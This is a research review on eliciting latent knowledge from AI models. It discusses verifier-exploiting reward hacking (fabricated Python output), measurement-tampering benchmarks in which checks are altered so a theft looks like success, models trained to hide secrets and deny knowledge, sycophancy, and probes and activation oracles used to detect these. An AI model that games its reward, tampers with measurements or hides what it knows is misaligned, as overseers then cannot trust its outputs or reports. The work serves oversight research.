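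Systematically accepting wrong answers was more harmful. In one condition, the verifier accepted any answer that was roughly right. Within about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy levelled off too low. In another condition, the verifier accepted anything containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy again levelled off. When the word was "python", they wrote text that looked like Python code and made up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

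The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict the damage. A verifier that accepted errors in only one direction accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted errors in both directions, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The effect of the trigger words depended on how often the models already used them and whether the answers containing them tended to be right.

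Egashira and colleagues designed the errors themselves, so they could watch the models learn to exploit them, which Wang and colleagues' test scores can't show. The results clearly distinguish learning what the verifier accepts from learning the truth. They don't show that a model represents what an overseer believes, since a habit of writing "python" is enough to exploit the errors.

These errors also make rejecting true answers look less harmful than it would be in the vault. A model doing sums can get round a rejection by switching to Chinese, but a reporter that must answer "yes" or "no" has only a false answer left when an overseer sees glare and rejects a true "yes". Invented errors may also be a poor guide to real ones. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that human label errors were harder to detect than the artificial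 noise used in earlier research.

Egashira and colleagues also tested using a perfect verifier for some training steps as a remedy. Using it for one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent the low plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it for every second step. Even when accuracy recovered, the trigger usually remained, because the models learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Some true labels can therefore restore accuracy without removing what the model learned from the false ones.

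### Doing without the unreliable labels

If labels on hard questions are unreliable, developers can leave them out. ELK's simplest training plan uses only easy questions, in the hope that the model will also answer hard ones truthfully, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. In unsupervised elicitation, developers use no labels and look for a feature inside the model that has the properties truth should have.

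The best-known unsupervised method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and three co-authors introduced in 2022. It trains a probe on pairs of prompts that assert and deny the same claim. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, its loss is

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term of the loss is small if the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small if the probe is confident. Truth satisfies both conditions, but so do other features. Suppose a professor in the prompt has endorsed one of two solutions. A probe that detects whether the professor agrees gives 1 to one version of the claim and 0 to the other, so its loss is zero whether or not the professor is right.

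Canavan and colleagues tested how often this happens. They applied unsupervised methods, easy-to-hard methods and combinations of the two to Llama 3.1, mostly the 8-billion-parameter version. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

The sycophancy test used GSM8K problems, each with a right and a wrong solution. The prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy compared with the unmodified problems. Other distractions had less effect. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed most scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient, meaning more prominent in the model's internal activity.

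This comes close to a test for human simulation, because the methods shifted from the right answer towards what a person in the prompt believed. It isn't conclusive, because the professor wasn't the overseer and none of the training labels rewarded agreement with him. An honest reporter might also give his opinion some weight if it couldn't solve the problem, since professors are usually right about school mathematics. A stricter test would use only problems that the model can solve by itself.

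Another test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for whether it was correct and another for its political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt asked about political leaning. They still did when the prompt asked about factual correctness, except for some probes that combined many directions in the model's internal activity.

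A reporter that is asked whether a statement is true, but reports whether it is left-wing, is neither truthful nor simulating a human, unless that human is extremely partisan. The LIAR result is therefore evidence against expecting reporters to be truthful by default, but it isn't evidence that they simulate humans. It also shows that a reporter might learn something other than the three targets.

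Two further tests used unusual collections of questions. In the first, every GSM8K solution in the training set was correct, and CCS and a related method did significantly worse than with a balanced set. The vault's owners could face the same problem, because most days involve no theft. In the second, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and not about the opinions. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but were nearly as confident about the opinions. Both tests measure accuracy and confidence, so they don't show whether a reporter is simulating anybody.

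The results are less discouraging for easy-to-hard generalization than for unsupervised methods. A probe that fails to generalize from comparing two numbers to judging political claims might still generalize between more similar tasks. Mallen and colleagues' probes lost only a little accuracy when they moved from the easiest to the hardest questions of the same kind. In a test on recognising malicious computer commands, Canavan and colleagues' own easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, while no other method scored above 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. They didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so their results don't show how a salient distraction would affect those methods.

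### Training that stops short of the optimum

Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 implies that an agent that is optimal in training copies every learnable mistake. The student models that beat their teachers don't contradict this, because they weren't optimal in training. They didn't fit their teachers' labels perfectly, and they failed to copy some of the errors.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows the difference in a small experiment with artificial data. A student trained on only 75 examples from a weak teacher fitted them all and was about as accurate as the teacher on new data. With 2,000 examples, it did better than the teacher. With 20,000, its accuracy rose early in training and then declined. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from theory that a strong model shouldn't train for too long on weak labels.

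But stopping early helps only if the model learns the truth before the errors. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer after about a tenth of the planned training, so ordinary training can quickly get close to the theorem's optimum when errors are easy to exploit. The quirky models, by contrast, had trouble learning the false labels for capitals and book authors during fine-tuning. Training may therefore fail to teach a model some errors that it could learn in principle.

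Developers would also have to know when to stop training, and they can't learn this from the faulty labels, because agreement with those labels may keep rising while accuracy falls. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled questions don't solve the problem either. They construct two worlds where the teachers' labels and the trained students are the same in both, but one student is better than its teacher in the first world and worse in the second. A modest number of true labels is enough to tell such worlds apart, and in their setting the number needed to choose between teachers doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation.

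That result assumes that the true labels come from a sample of the questions the student will face. The vault's owners have true labels only for scenes that people can check or stage. They could use those labels to decide when to stop training for scenes of that kind. But a reporter that still corrects the overseer's mistakes on ordinary days may already have learned to repeat the overseer's wrong "yes" for a theft that nobody knows how to stage.

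## Experiments in which measurements and reality disagree

Researchers need cases like the perfect fake to distinguish a truthful reporter from one that only fits the recorded measurements. In these cases, every instrument shows a good outcome but the actual outcome is bad.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets of cases where measurements and reality disagree. They call it measurement tampering when an AI makes several measurements show success without achieving it. For example, a model might force its code's tests to pass while leaving the program broken.

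### A vault written in Python

The dataset closest to ELK consists of short computer programs. Each begins with a vault, a list containing a diamond. A protector and a robber then act on the vault, and the program ends with three measurements. A language model serves as the predictor and learns to predict the measurements from the program's text.

| What happens in the program | Greatest shine is 5? | Greatest hardness is 5? | Printed contents include "Diamond"? | Diamond in the vault? |
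|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robber takes the diamond. | No | No | No | No |
| The protector adds a piece of shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The protector adds a hard rock and alters two of the checks, and the robber takes the diamond. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the third program, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list, makes the shine check return 5 every time, and replaces the printed contents with a fixed text that mentions a diamond. The robber removes the diamond, which is the last object in the list, and all three measurements still come out positive.

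Roger and colleagues score each method by its AUROC for telling real successes from fake ones. The second and third programs leave the same record, so a reporter that used only the three results would score 0.5, as would a simulator of an overseer who saw only those results. Scoring higher requires information from the program itself, which corresponds to the vault's plan of action. The test can therefore distinguish a truthful reporter from the other two targets, but not those two from each other.

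The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, built from 29 simple kinds of action. The measurements are always right on these programs, as the labels are on ELK's easy scenes. The other 20,000 programs are untrusted and also use 76 harder kinds of action. Of the untrusted programs, 8,000 are real successes and 2,000 are fakes, in which the measurements wrongly show that the diamond is there. A reporter that believed the measurements whenever they showed the diamond would be wrong in a fifth of those cases. All the programs come with measurements, but none has a separate label for whether the diamond is there.

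### Finding the fakes without labels for them

One baseline trains a model on only the trusted programs to predict whether all the measurements are positive, in the hope that it will learn to detect the diamond. A second trains a model to predict the measurements on all the programs, in the hope that it will be less confident about the fakes. Most of the other methods train a probe on this second model's internal activity.

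The most successful method, probing for evidence of tampering, uses failed attempts at tampering. The measurements disagree in 3,000 of the untrusted programs, perhaps because the robber took the diamond and the protector had altered only the shine check. Roger and colleagues treat this disagreement as a sign of something like tampering. They train a probe to distinguish these programs from the trusted ones, and it may then also detect tampering that succeeded completely.

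Another method, called dirtiness probing, learns to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes will look stranger than real successes. A third removes some information before training the probe. If z is the model's internal activity and n is the direction from the average failed record to the average successful one, scaled to length 1, the method replaces z with

$$z' = z - \langle z, n \rangle\, n.$$

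Real and fake successes have the same measurements, so they must differ along some other direction. The remaining method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model itself. It leaves part of the untrusted data out of one training objective, so that the model is less likely to learn to associate signs of tampering with positive measurements.

The other three datasets have the same structure. The table gives the model's AUROC for predicting that all measurements are positive, then describes how well the methods tell real successes from fakes.

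| Dataset | Hidden fact | Predicting the measurements | Telling real from fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still in the list | 0.93 | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really meets its profit target | 0.91 | Probing for tampering does best but is far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | 0.75 | Probing for tampering beats the baselines but stays well below the ceiling |
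| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | 0.80 | No method improves much on the baselines |

The ceiling for these methods is a probe trained on the true answers. In discussing the individual results on the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues write that no method comes close to this ceiling, but in their summary they write that four do. Either way, a model that learned only to predict measurements contained some usable information about the diamond, and the researchers could extract part of it without true labels for the hard programs.

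The results on the stories are more worrying for ELK's simplest training plan. Probes trained only on trusted stories, the easy cases, did worse than guessing. They scored clearly below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted what an auditor would find, and decided whether the AI in the story would really have made the money. A high score therefore means agreement with GPT-4's opinion. The diamond programs are less realistic, but running them shows where the diamond actually is.

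Even there, a method can score well without having found a diamond detector. The validation set leaves out programs in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without the diamond. A detector that flagged any tampering would therefore do as well on this set as one that tracked the diamond. Roger and colleagues allow this deliberately, because either detector could discourage an AI from tampering. But if the vault's owners relied on a tampering detector, they might reject a plan that interfered with a sensor but kept the diamond safe.

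The best method also needs some tampering attempts to fail. In the text and function datasets, failed attempts don't leave strong evidence, which might explain the weaker results. The models also predicted the measurements in these datasets less accurately, so they may have had less knowledge to extract.

### Later work on detecting tampering

Few later papers report scores on these four datasets, so there is no clear recent figure to compare with the 2023 results. The closest recent work is on detecting other kinds of abnormal computation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents a method that flags a new input when little of the model's behaviour on it can be traced to trusted examples. The method scored above 0.98 on backdoors in language models, which are planted behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. It also worked when the backdoor's makers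 had disguised the model's internal activity, which defeats some other detectors.

That score doesn't carry over to the problem of the diamond in the vault. As Roger and colleagues note, a model can have a backdoor without tracking any fact about the world, whereas predicting several measurements well should require tracking what they measure. Also, backdoor researchers who have trusted examples usually draw them from the same distribution as the normal inputs, while the vault's owners have trusted examples only for easy scenes.

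Detection can depend heavily on the model, too. The research group EleutherAI used anomaly detection to tell Bob's prompts from Alice's in quirky language models, with an average AUROC of 0.95. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model instead, the detector did much worse outside arithmetic, although the model had still learned Bob's errors. The detector worked best when prompts for Alice and Bob produced widely separated internal activity. It may have been detecting the change of character more than the falsehood of the answers.

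### Asking questions about activations

A probe answers one question, chosen in advance, with one number. The reporter in ELK should answer any question, and activation oracles come closer to that. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The model under study corresponds to ELK's predictor, and the oracle to its reporter.

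The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the original model on a text and record its activations at one or more tokens.
2. Write a question for the oracle, with a placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. Add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activity at the placeholders.
4. Adjust the oracle so that its answer moves towards the label.

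In the third step, if h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the recorded one, the new activation is

$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The formula scales v to the length of h, so recordings from different layers arrive at the same strength.

The labels come from about a million examples. In some 600,000, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the recorded tokens. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true, and 64,000 concern the instructions a chatbot has received. Each label is a fact about the text or the statement, so nobody has to judge what an activation means, which avoids one source of error that affects human-labelled reporters.

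Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles to models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The oracles had not been trained on activations from these models. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that also used the model's internals. In another, a model followed an encoded instruction but refused to reveal it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. A third set of models had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it.

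On one of the three kinds of secret, a method that used only the model's text did better than looking inside the model. In the strongest text-only method, the model continued a user message that began with words like "The secret is".

Oracles can also describe what further training has changed. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted a model's original activations from those it produced after training on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the differences to an oracle and passed its descriptions to an AI agent that investigated the model. The agent's average score was 2 out of 5, about the same as with an earlier method. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the training but not that the advice was bad.

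### Translating or reconstructing the text

Activations encode much of the text that produced them. An oracle could therefore recover the text and answer as an outside reader would, without using anything else the model had computed. Researchers call this text inversion. It resembles human simulation because the answer comes from the visible evidence rather than from the model's conclusions. Training can also reward it, since an oracle that recovers a film review can classify the review as positive or negative from the text alone.

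The secret-word test is a good control for this. The word isn't in the prompt, and the oracle began as a copy of a model that had never learned it, so reconstructing a prompt that asks for the secret word wouldn't reveal the word.

The encoded instruction is weaker evidence because the model receives this secret in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. An oracle that reconstructed the encoded text exactly could in principle decode it, although Karvonen and colleagues say that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone.

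PersonaQA tests for text inversion. Researchers train a model on invented biographies of 100 people, then collect its activations on a sentence that gives only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle must identify Maria's favourite food from those activations. An earlier study with this design found that activation readers did little better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles reached about 14% accuracy with the openly available models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy given the same activations. With Claude Haiku 3.5, they reached 35%.

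These figures suggest that the oracles extract a little information beyond what is in the text. It is unclear how much the activations contained. The models with the invented biographies answered over 80% of direct questions correctly but did barely better than chance when the questions were rephrased as yes or no, so the activations may not have represented all the facts about a person when the model was given only a name.

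*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) built a similar control into the training data. A language model split another model's written reasoning into two parts, then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first but might plausibly be answerable from the activations on the first. Replacing the old questions about instructions with these raised the score on the researchers' own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where guessing scores 0. Other changes, such as using activations from several layers, raised it to 0.435.

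They also compared an oracle with a reader of the full text by asking each why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning and try another. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with activations from the last token alone. It scored 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens, which was more than the model itself scored when given the same question and the full text. This is a fairer test than comparing the oracle with chance, because a reader of the text can often guess well. Even so, 2.10 out of 5 is a poor result for an owner who wants to rely on the answer.

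### Wrong answers and missing ones

An oracle that doesn't reconstruct the text can still make something up. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs often guessed wrongly, and that they hadn't trained it to express uncertainty. Bauer and colleagues asked the same question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. Without this filter, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time on secret words when using the activation at a single token. The filter kept answers for 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were right.

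With the filter, the oracle would answer 194 of every 1,000 questions and get about 183 right. Without it, the oracle would get 466 right and 534 wrong. The filter removes nearly all the errors along with more than half of the correct answers. It might suit owners who would reject any plan the oracle doesn't confidently call safe. But agreement only shows that the oracle is consistent, and a reporter that always reconstructed the same misleading text would be consistent too.

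An oracle's probabilities sometimes contain better information than its answers. Some oracles tend to answer "No" to every yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy, in which a model flatters the user or goes along with their views, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than chance. But the probability it gave to "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct, and ranking the cases by that probability gave an AUROC of 0.83. To use this signal, developers need some cases with known answers so they can set a threshold.

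A model may have a concept even if an oracle fails to mention it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts because of further training. It distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words. If an oracle never reports theft, the vault may be safe, or the oracle may have a blind spot for theft.

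*Split Personality Training* (2026) makes a model its own reporter by giving it a second, honest persona that comments on what the model has done. When tested on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward, the persona detected the exploitation with 96% accuracy. Since outsiders couldn't have known about the invented flaws, this is good evidence that the persona drew on the model's own knowledge. However, a different model wrote the persona's training data, and the researchers accept that this makes some reliance on shortcuts unavoidable. For example, the persona could predict what that other model would say, which is evaluation simulation.

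Bauer and colleagues expect better oracles to come from natural language autoencoders, which learn to compress an activation into a description in words and then rebuild the activation from that description. Training them needs no human labels. But, like a reporter rewarded for helping a second AI, an autoencoder could use words as a code, so its description could help to rebuild the activation without being true in the ordinary sense of its words.

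### Why the known answers matter

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the true state and used it both to choose their methods and to score them. Roger and colleagues kept the true labels for untrusted examples out of their detectors' training but used them to decide which techniques to feature in the paper. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each kind of secret and chose between them using validation prompts. Bauer and colleagues compared layers by benchmark score. These are normal ways to develop a method, but the vault's owners couldn't use them for a theft that nobody can check. If two reporters disagreed about the theft, the owners would have to choose between them based on how each had done on other questions.

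Needing to know the answer also limits which facts researchers can study. They can score answers about a secret word or an object in a Python list because they put it there and can name it. None of these tests includes an ontology mismatch in which people have no word for what the model has worked out.

In the experiments with secret-keeping models, the fact in question is about the model itself. If a model's secret word is "tree", then "tree" is the right answer, whatever is true outside the model. These experiments are therefore closer to a test of honest reporting than of truth about the world.

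Roger and colleagues used fixed examples, so their experiments didn't test the detectors against attempts to evade them. When developers train an AI against a detector, training may favour tampering that the detector misses. The researchers identify this as a gap for later work.

People have begun to use oracles for oversight. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an oracle activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model and asks it oversight questions about transcripts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use, and repeats the question with the options swapped in case the oracle tends to pick the last one. The model was built for the study, so the researchers have some idea of what the answer should be. They would not have this guide for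 an ordinary model, and an oracle that had only recognised the wording of a typical test could give the same answer as one that had found the model's belief.
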